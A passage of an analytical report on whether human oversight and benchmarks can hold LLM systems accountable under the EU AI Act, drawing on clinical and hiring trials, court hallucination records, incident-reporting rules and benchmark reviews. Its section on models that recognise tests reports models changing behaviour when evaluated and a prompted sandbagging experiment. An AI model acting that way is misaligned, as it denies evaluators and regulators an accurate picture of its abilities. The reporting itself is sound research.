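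The payment scheme may have contributed, because it rewarded good predictions rather than equal treatment. Real employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

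### Where people and models do better together

The most realistic favourable evidence comes from a chain of private clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits there linked an LLM assistant to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of an almost identical tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. GPT-4o read the notes of 52 of the officers as they typed and showed them a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

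Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit for patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the LLM group. Part of that improvement may reflect better record-keeping, since officers could copy the model's text into their notes.

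When the tool showed a red signal, the officers tended to rely on it too little. Experts reviewed 1,000 such alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Specialists can also catch a model's errors. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an LLM's responses. They identified most hallucinations and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations that nobody noticed.

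Other gains reflect access to knowledge more than oversight. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with an LLM found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. A student who copied a good model's answers would have done just as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 participants in which qualified doctors gained much less. They scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without, although the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without one.

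### Why the results differ

Deferring to a model can look like a dangerous bias in one trial and sound judgement in another, depending largely on how often the advice is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, half of the altered set of recommendations contained errors, so deferring led to mistakes. In Kenya, experts considered only about 4% of the reviewed alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so officers who always deferred would have done well.

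People also need evidence to check a model's advice against. A cardiologist can look at the scan when a model mentions a feature that isn't there, but someone choosing between two equally good CVs has no such evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

The timing of a model's output may also matter, because people who have already formed a view can compare it with the output. The Kenyan tool gave feedback on notes that the officer had already begun, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants saw the recommendations alongside the CVs. But none of these trials varied the timing alone, so this remains a plausible guess.

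Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, about as long as a typical consultation in the Kenyan clinics, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Their 20 hours of training did not prevent this, though they might have done worse without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that LLM support may help more when doctors have had such training or when the tool fits how they already work.

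### Whether explanations help

Article 14 expects overseers to interpret outputs correctly. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people do this. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI help, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

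| Format | GPT-4's answer correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

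Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column gives little support to that. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got almost no explanation. Some of their advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The format still had an effect after adjusting statistically for this, but not in a comparison limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Perhaps the reasoning mainly persuaded doctors to accept good answers.

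When the first diagnosis on the list of five was wrong, radiologists still followed it in most cases, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In every format, radiologists followed the advice about as often when the accompanying explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

An explanation can therefore improve results without improving oversight. A recruiter may even check an LLM's score less because the LLM gave a convincing reason for it, even though that reason had no effect on the score.

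### What to measure

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no decision about each applicant and a recruiter may reverse it. The tool is wrong in a share e of cases. The recruiter catches a share d of its errors, and wrongly reverses a share f of its correct decisions. The final error rate is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and the recruiter overseeing it catches 40% of the errors but reverses 5% of the correct decisions, the final error rate is 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%, slightly worse than the tool alone. If a better model reduces the tool's error rate to 2% and the recruiter's habits stay the same, the final rate is about 6.1%, about three times the tool's own. Oversight reduces errors only if the overseer corrects more wrong decisions than they reverse correct ones, so an overseer of a very accurate system has to be very selective about which decisions to reverse.

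A provider can measure all three quantities by having the tool decide a set of cases alone, some recruiters decide them alone, and other recruiters decide them with the tool, using the real screen and a realistic time limit. The set should contain known errors of the kind the tool actually makes, but they should be fairly rare, because recruiters who see an error in every second case will probably become unusually watchful. With errors in 5% of cases, 20 recruiters who review 100 cases each would see 100 errors in total. That is enough to estimate the share they catch to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if recruiters differ a lot.

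To test for bias, the provider can extend the counterfactual test to the recruiters by giving different recruiters the same CVs under different names and comparing the final shortlists. After launch, the employer can compare outcomes between groups and check which candidates' rejections its recruiters reverse. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) calls for monitoring the outcomes that people and AI produce together, because testing the AI alone misses the bias that its users add.

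Article 14 sets no minimum for any of these figures, but it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of that. A job description that gives a recruiter the final say would not be enough evidence. If recruiters make more errors or treat groups less equally with the tool than without it, the provider should change the tool or how recruiters use it before listing them as a safeguard.

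## Failures recorded in deployed systems

A trial with recruiters lasts a few hours or weeks, and the participants know they are being studied. Once an employer adopts a tool, recruiters use it for years, applicants learn how to write for it, and a wrong score can keep somebody from getting a job. Records from this period can reveal failures that no tester thought of, and sometimes how those failures affected people. But they omit any failure that nobody noticed, and they seldom include how many times people used the system.

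### Why fifty reports can be better than five

Suppose that an incident database contains 50 reports about hiring tool A and five about hiring tool B. If a tool handles N cases and gets a share q of them wrong, and somebody notices and reports a share r of those errors, the number of reports is:

R = N × q × r

The database gives only R. In this invented example, A handled a hundred times as many applications as B:

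| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 5 |
| Applications handled | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 applications | 5 | 50 |
| Errors per 100,000, if people report half the errors of both tools | 10 | 100 |
| Errors per 100,000, if people report half of B's errors but one in 200 of A's | 1,000 | 100 |

Tool A has ten times as many recorded failures as the other tool, but a tenth as many per application. If A's users rarely notice its errors, its true failure rate is ten times higher than the other tool's. Ranking the two tools therefore requires knowing both N and r.

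The share of errors that people report varies widely between uses. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every citation, while a rejected job applicant usually sees neither her score nor anyone else's CV. A longer list of reported failures in court than in hiring therefore doesn't show that LLMs work better in hiring.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide one of the longest public records of LLM failures. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim before a New York court in 2023. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. The judge fined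 the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the false citations instead of correcting them.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, began collecting decisions about hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions as a judgement call. He does not try to collect every false citation or every use of AI in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so he finds more where courts publish more. Of the 2,184 cases listed in October, 1,492 (68%) were American, according to Vaquill,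 a company that writes about the database for risk managers. Charlotin attributes his strong American coverage to easier access to court information.

The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Meanwhile, AI use has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers use LLMs more and courts find fewer fabrications, the rate of fabrications per filing has probably dropped.

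The drop may be smaller than it looks, however. Charlotin's total rose by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 new cases in that time. The rest are presumably older decisions that he found late, and he will probably find more from the recent quarters. Courts also rule some time after a filing is made, so the latest figures partly reflect older models.

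The weakness in these cases is hallucination, but it caused harm only because someone didn't check the output. The evidence for this is stronger in some records than in others. In *Mata*, Charlotin could name the tool. The tool is unidentified in another early case, from Maine, in which a person without a lawyer lost the claim and had to pay costs over two invented cases. Hicks notes that most of the recorded cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. An invented precedent can harm them more than a $5,000 fine harms a law firm.

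Sometimes it is not clear whether an LLM was involved. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 supposedly documented incidents in its tracker, with generative AI as the system involved. The lawyer's denial does not prove that she used no AI, but the tracker should have marked the cause as unknown.

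British figures also differ because of counting rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which retells a report in the *Guardian*. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling invented by an AI. The barrister Lee (2026) counts 100 cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, but he covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases. Neither number is wrong, and a journalist could use either to argue that the problem is large or small.

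Most of these cases do not bear directly on the AI Act's high-risk rules. In the administration of justice, Annex III covers systems intended for courts and those acting on their behalf, so a lawyer's AI research assistant would normally fall outside it. Still, the cases show that trained professionals with a duty to check do not always check, even when it takes a few minutes and the penalty is public.

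### A police officer's prompt

Public authorities use general-purpose assistants too. In an English case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim personal statement, which tells a court how a crime has affected someone. Bot Mutiny quotes the prompt, which asked for "the most tear-jerking" statement and the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, and the police force removed the officer from frontline duty.

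The harm in this case was to the reliability of evidence, because a court needs the witness's own account. The case does not belong under any of the three limits of LLMs, since nothing in the published account suggests that Copilot invented facts, gave inconsistent answers or treated a group unfairly. As far as anyone has established, Copilot did what the officer asked, and the officer was wrong to ask. It is also unclear whether the statement affected the outcome, since the Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's application to challenge the four-year sentence.

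Labelling the case "AI failure" in a database would lead readers to the wrong remedy, because a more accurate model would have written an equally improper statement, perhaps a more moving one. To prevent a repetition, a force has to control what its officers may use the assistant for and keep the prompts so that someone can check how they used it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent hiring case is still undecided. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim in a federal court in California that Workday's software, which more than 11,500 organisations use, discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim about age, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to dissolve that group and refuse the wider class actions, which Workday says could cover millions of applicants.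 The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them with different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. This account does not establish that any of the features used an LLM, so the case is evidence about how hard it is to prove bias in hiring software, but not yet about bias in LLMs.

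No court has found that the software discriminated. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It adds that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data handed over does not include ages.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail anyway, so even if a biased feature had cut older applicants' chances of an interview from 5% to 4%, nearly all of them would have been rejected or heard nothing at both kinds of employer. To test for bias, an expert would have to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and off.

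In an earlier ruling, reported in Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the judge let the claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. The ruling concerned which law applies and did not address whether the tools are biased. After three years of litigation, it is still not settled whether the software even assessed most of the people who have joined the age claim, a question that a log entry for each application could have resolved quickly.

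### Clinics that counted their patients

Unlike the court records, data from the Kenyan clinics in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues show how many patients were treated, with and without the LLM assistant, and that treatment failed for about 2% of them. The data also include an error rate for the tool's red alerts, about 4% in the 1,000 that experts reviewed. If those alerts were a random sample, the margin of error is about ±1.2 percentage points.

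A clinic can use a rate like this to decide whether the advice is good enough and to notice if it gets worse. But reviewing alerts misses the patients for whom the model wrongly showed green, so somebody also has to examine visits that raised no alert. The experts in Kenya did this indirectly when they graded visits from both groups.

The reviewers established that individual alerts gave inaccurate advice, but not that this advice harmed patients. Once every officer has the tool, there is also no comparison group. If treatment failures then rose from 2% to 3%, the cause might equally be a new version of the model or a malaria season. To tell these apart, a clinic could temporarily switch the tool off for a few randomly chosen officers after each major update.

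### Logs and monitoring

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people to recognise risks and substantial modifications, meaning unplanned changes that call for a new assessment. They must also support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification. For an LLM that scores CVs, a useful entry would contain:

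- the CV as the model received it, and any passages that the software added to it
- the standing instructions, the model version and the temperature
- the score and any reasons shown to the recruiter
- what the recruiter decided

Without the model version and the instructions, nobody can rerun the case. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short for a discrimination claim. The applications in *Mobley* span six years, so an employer that deleted its logs after six months would have destroyed nearly all the evidence. But keeping millions of CVs for years puts applicants' privacy at risk, and data protection law limits it.

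Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, from deployers or other sources, and use them to check that the system still meets the requirements. These data could supply the missing count of uses, since the provider can add up cases across all its customers. They could also reveal changes over time, such as answers getting worse after someone updates the documents that a tool retrieves. But the provider does not have to publish the results, so outsiders may learn little from them.

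Article 12 applies from the same postponed dates as the other requirements, 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems under the main list of product laws. It explains that the Commission's original proposal delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same date for incident reporting in general, though this was also the date before the amendment.

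If that reading is right, providers must report incidents well over a year before they must build the logs needed to investigate them. Deployers' duties are also postponed, so an employer might not yet have to tell the provider about an incident that the provider has to report. The classification rule in Article 6 is postponed as well, and a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the rule applies, and that there is therefore nothing to report. That argument is untested, so a cautious provider should set up its reporting now.

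### When a failure becomes a reportable incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on sale. The fullest explanation of this duty is the European Commission's *DRAFT GUIDANCE ARTICLE 73 AI ACT* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

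The deadline depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | Report at the latest |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" across several member states | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

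A provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. The deployer must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. The authority then has seven days to act.

Harm that an AI system causes indirectly can also be reportable. The Commission's examples include a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis of a scan and a bank that refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. The provider must therefore report such harm even though a human made the decision, unless the harm came from wrong and unexpected use.

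The Commission's idea of a malfunction fits LLMs less well. A system malfunctions if it does not work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. A provider that promises little is therefore unlikely to fall short. If the documentation says that scores may vary by two points between runs, and an applicant loses an interview because of a two-point variation, the system has not malfunctioned.

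Before informing the authority, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The Commission lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. A provider that builds on someone else's LLM can comply only if it controls which version it uses, because the LLM's developer might otherwise replace the model during those 15 days.

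Other laws already require incident reports in some sectors. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights infringements, and injuries fall under the device rules. The Commission interprets the Act similarly for financial firms that already report major computer failures. For a bank's credit-scoring system, discrimination is therefore the main thing left to report under Article 73.

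### Many small biased decisions

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlike the other categories of harm, this one does not contain the word "serious", so on a literal reading, a single unlawful rejection because of a woman's name would be reportable.

The Commission reads it much more narrowly. In its draft, only infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights under the EU Charter "on a large scale" are reportable, because authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. This brings the Act closer to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which requires a serious violation of human rights or a serious breach of the law. The worry about volume is reasonable, but the Act's definition does not include the words "on a large scale", and the Court of Justice may not accept that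 limit.

A pattern can qualify under the draft. The Commission gives the examples of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender and a credit model that uses postcodes and so systematically rejects people from mainly minority neighbourhoods. Both systems exclude people, whereas the gaps researchers have measured in LLMs are mostly small shifts in scores, which the draft does not discuss.

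Hoffstedde and colleagues measured a small gap in favour of women in Japan, which could mean interviews for 5.6% of women and 4.5% of men. Among 50,000 male applicants, about 250 would lose an interview. That is arguably a large scale, and losing an interview because of one's sex is a significant interference. But the Commission asks whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the fault, and any particular rejected man has only about a 0.5% chance of being one of the 250. An authority would therefore find no incident if it applied this test to each man separately, but would find 250 victims if it applied the test to the whole group. The second approach makes more sense for software that applies the same fault to everyone, but the draft doesn't specify which to use.

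A single employer may also have too few applicants to detect bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5.6% and 4.5%, an employer needs about 6,200 applicants of each sex, which would take 25 years to collect at 500 applicants a year. A vendor with a hundred such customers could collect the same number in three months, if the customers record applicants' sex and share the data. EU law protects data on ethnicity more strictly than data on sex, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends to deployers the exceptional permission to process sensitive data to detect bias where this is strictly necessary.

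A difference in interview rates would still not prove discrimination, because the men and women who applied may have had different qualifications. The vendor could find out more by running a counterfactual test on logged CVs with the same version of the model. But the test could also oblige it to report what it finds, since the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A vendor can therefore avoid starting that period by never comparing groups. Authorities can counter this by using Article 72 to ask every provider of a hiring tool to show when it last made the comparison and on how many applicants.

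## Reviews of the tests and surveys of experts

A provider that must show an authority how it tested a system will often cite benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It has *construct validity* if its scores support the claims based on them. Repeating a test does not establish construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), an overview of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still cover too little of its subject.

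### What a medical exam score measures

Developers often report that their models pass medical licensing exams. Examiners have refined these exams over decades by observing how people perform, but nobody has comparable evidence that the exams measure the same thing in an LLM.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, checked this against hospital records. They took questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from US licensing exams, and matched each with ten real cases in which a doctor's plan named the same drug or diagnosis. They then calculated:

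α = P(right on the real case | right on the exam question)

If the exam predicted practice perfectly, α would be close to 1. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases, and its α was 0.29. A doctor could therefore infer almost nothing from a correct exam answer about how GPT-4 would do on the matching patients. Llama 3 did worse on the exam (54%) but better on the real cases (48%). Part of GPT-4's low score on the real cases is due to its often giving no answer to the notes. Two patients with the same diagnosis may also have little else in common. These models are old, so the experiment is now useful mainly for showing that hospitals can run such a check.

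Medical exam scores are an indirect measure of how safely a model advises patients. In their trial of medical chatbots, Bean and colleagues also gave the three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the trial. In all 30 comparisons (three models across ten scenarios), the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who named a relevant condition. Some exam scores above 80% corresponded to user results below 20%, and the two were largely uncorrelated.

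When the models received the full description of a case without a user involved, they nearly always named a relevant condition but chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. A model can recognise an illness and still misjudge how urgently the patient needs help. An exam score is therefore reasonable evidence of medical knowledge but poor evidence of safe advice, which also depends on asking about missing symptoms, judging urgency and making sure the patient understands.

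Newer health benchmarks only partly close this gap. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) objects that HealthBench, which OpenAI uses in its system cards, deducts points only for dangers that doctors listed in advance for a particular question, though there are countless other ways to give bad advice. The review *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (November 2026) found that every reusable benchmark in its field scored a single reply, so none could test a whole conversation, and that only one included a check of its scoring method.

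### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Medicine is not unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, nearly all published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an LLM discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for LLMs, then answered 21 questions about each.

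| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence or arguments that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned something that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as "harmlessness".

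The low figure for statistics has practical consequences. If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so a rival with 83% may be no better, but a buyer who sees only the two scores cannot know this.

The shares in the table are approximate. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This disagreement makes the decimals unreliable, but it is too small to turn 16% into a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many of those in system cards.

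In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 works from 2014 to 2024, which they found by following the references and later citations of well-known critical papers. They sorted the criticism into nine problems, including poor documentation, commercial incentives and gaming. Because they looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, their review can't show how common each problem is. In one case they describe, an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it would have been least useful for patients not yet diagnosed.

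Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot currently rely solely, or even mainly, on benchmarks for the assurance they want. They think regulators need standard benchmarks less than they need a standard way to judge which benchmarks to trust. This is the researchers' view, not the Commission's position.

### Bias tests that track other abilities

If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order, and that order should differ from the ranking on a reasoning test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

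Bias benchmarks often disagreed. Accuracy on BBQ, the set of questions about people from different groups, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. A model may give the stereotypical answer to an ambiguous question because it is biased or because it fails to detect that the text doesn't contain the answer. Models that reason better will therefore tend to score better, however biased they are. This finding does not apply to BBQ's separate bias score, but Desai and colleagues note that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new model.

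A second benchmark, the fairness part of DecodingTrust, has a different flaw. A model must predict from details such as age, education, race and sex whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it gets a lower score if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more accurate information about real income inequality may therefore score worse. The test still has some value, because a lender that relied on such information could well be discriminating, but the score doesn't separate the information a model has from how it would treat an applicant.

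The form of a test also mattered more than its subject. Model rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to those on its race questions than to those on other benchmarks' gender questions. The benchmarks could still be well made, because "bias" may cover several separate things. Either way, a provider cannot infer from a good result on one bias benchmark that its hiring tool would do well on another, let alone on real CVs.

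### Leaked questions

Developers train LLMs on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are also available. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would get a share a of the others right, its score is:

s = c + (1 − c)a

A model that can really solve 70% of such problems, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, scores 76%. That six-point gain could easily put it ahead of a better model.

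Eriksson and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none that appeared later. They also cite a count from October 2024 in which developers had reported on the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

Leaks can occur even when a developer acts in good faith, because other websites copy the questions. Developers also keep the training methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks, which gradually fits their models to those benchmarks even if no question leaks. *Measuring what Matters* recommends keeping some questions secret and checking for leaks as part of the benchmark. The provider of a CV tool can write new test cases, but it should also make sure the LLM's developer may not train on what it submits during testing.

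### Models that recognise a test

Tests overstate a model's ability when their questions have leaked, and they can also overstate how well it behaves if it recognises that it is being tested. According to a press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by the news agency AAP, some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

A model can also do worse on a test than it is able to, which researchers call "sandbagging". In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues recount, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus failed tests of dangerous abilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones. The researchers had prompted them to do this, so the experiment does not show that models sandbag unprompted.

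Nobody knows how much it affects ordinary bias tests when a model recognises that it is being tested, partly because developers can count only the cases where the model writes about it. A provider can make its tests harder to recognise by submitting one CV at a time, in the product's normal prompt, and mixing the test cases with copies of genuine applications. If the gap between groups is much larger in the employer's records than in the test, test recognition is one possible cause, along with real differences between the applicants.

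### COMPL-AI: from legal principles to scores

Researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to turn the AI Act into measurable requirements (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024, *COMPL-AI Framework*). They started with six ethical principles listed in the Act's preamble, such as transparency and technical robustness, and searched the Act for provisions under each. They translated these provisions into 18 technical requirements and attached existing benchmarks where they could. For robustness, for example, they used a general-knowledge test with spelling mistakes and paraphrases. They scored each result from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores.

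Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure explainability or "corrigibility", which here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. They derived no technical requirement for human oversight, because they tested models in isolation and oversight depends on the system around the model. Benchmarks for some other requirements did not distinguish between models. All 12 models got full marks for protecting personal data, because the test could not detect any memorised data, and all got zero for watermarking their text.

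GPT-4 Turbo received an interpretability score of 0.98 out of 1, although nobody outside OpenAI could examine its internal workings. Because no method for explaining large models was practical enough, the researchers had instead measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration does not tell a recruiter why a model gave a candidate a particular score. The researchers acknowledged that it covers only part of the requirement, but a reader who sees only the 0.98 would not know this.

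COMPL-AI's bias and fairness scores rely partly on BBQ and DecodingTrust, so they may partly reflect reasoning and knowledge. Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI's scores do not establish legal compliance.

### VERA: the same scores on a bank's dashboard

Two years later, the French bank BNP Paribas and Dalhousie University built a tool on top of COMPL-AI. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard for staff who approve AI systems but don't write code. It scores the 12 requirements for which COMPL-AI has benchmarks and records each test run's energy use. Of the other five requirements, named reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility, and staff fill in forms for the remaining three. Relying on people for these five is more honest than inventing scores, but it does not solve the problem of measuring them.

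In a demonstration, Quériaux and colleagues ran four small open models on five requirements. All four scored 1.000 for robustness because the proper test could not run and a simpler substitute gave every model full marks. All four scored 0.728 for privacy because that test scanned a set of invented bank documents and not the model. The dashboard combines four requirements into a "Trust Factor" out of 100:

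35 × cyber resilience + 25 × toxicity + 20 × privacy + 20 × robustness

Robustness and privacy thus contributed 34.6 points to every model's total, and the totals ranged only from 58.9 to 67.0, so more than half of each total would have been the same for any model. The formula leaves out bias and fairness, so a model that discriminated against women could have the same Trust Factor as one that did not. The dashboard does label the substitute robustness test as a substitute, and its creators call the Trust Factor a navigation aid, not a verdict.

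They also tested whether people read the results more accurately on the dashboard than in the raw files. Ten employees, nine of them AI researchers, answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with the dashboard and 27 of 60 with the raw files. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants did worse with the dashboard on one type of question, about how many benchmarks the results were based on (3 of 10 correct, against 7 of 10 with the raw files). This matters because a compliance officer needs to know how much testing is behind a score. Nine of the ten completed a questionnaire and rated the dashboard's usefulness at 4.36 out of 5. None of them worked in compliance, so the survey is weak evidence about the dashboard's intended users.

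### What experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, is the broadest recent statement of expert opinion. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. Because it is a joint review of the evidence, with no random sample or response rate, it shows what a large and varied group was willing to publish together, but not what share of researchers holds a given view.

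On reliability, the experts report that failures such as hallucinations have become less common. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, they add that even developers often cannot predict how a model will behave, and that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. On interpretability, they think researchers still understand too little about how models work, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. On bias, the 2025 edition cited scholars who question how much the fairness theorems matter in practice.

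Experts disagree more about how long these limits will last. On hallucination, Kalai and colleagues expect better scoring to help, while Xu and colleagues consider the problem permanent. On interpretability, Cammarata is more hopeful than the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Explainability had no benchmark in COMPL-AI in 2024 and still has none in VERA, which is evidence against quick success.

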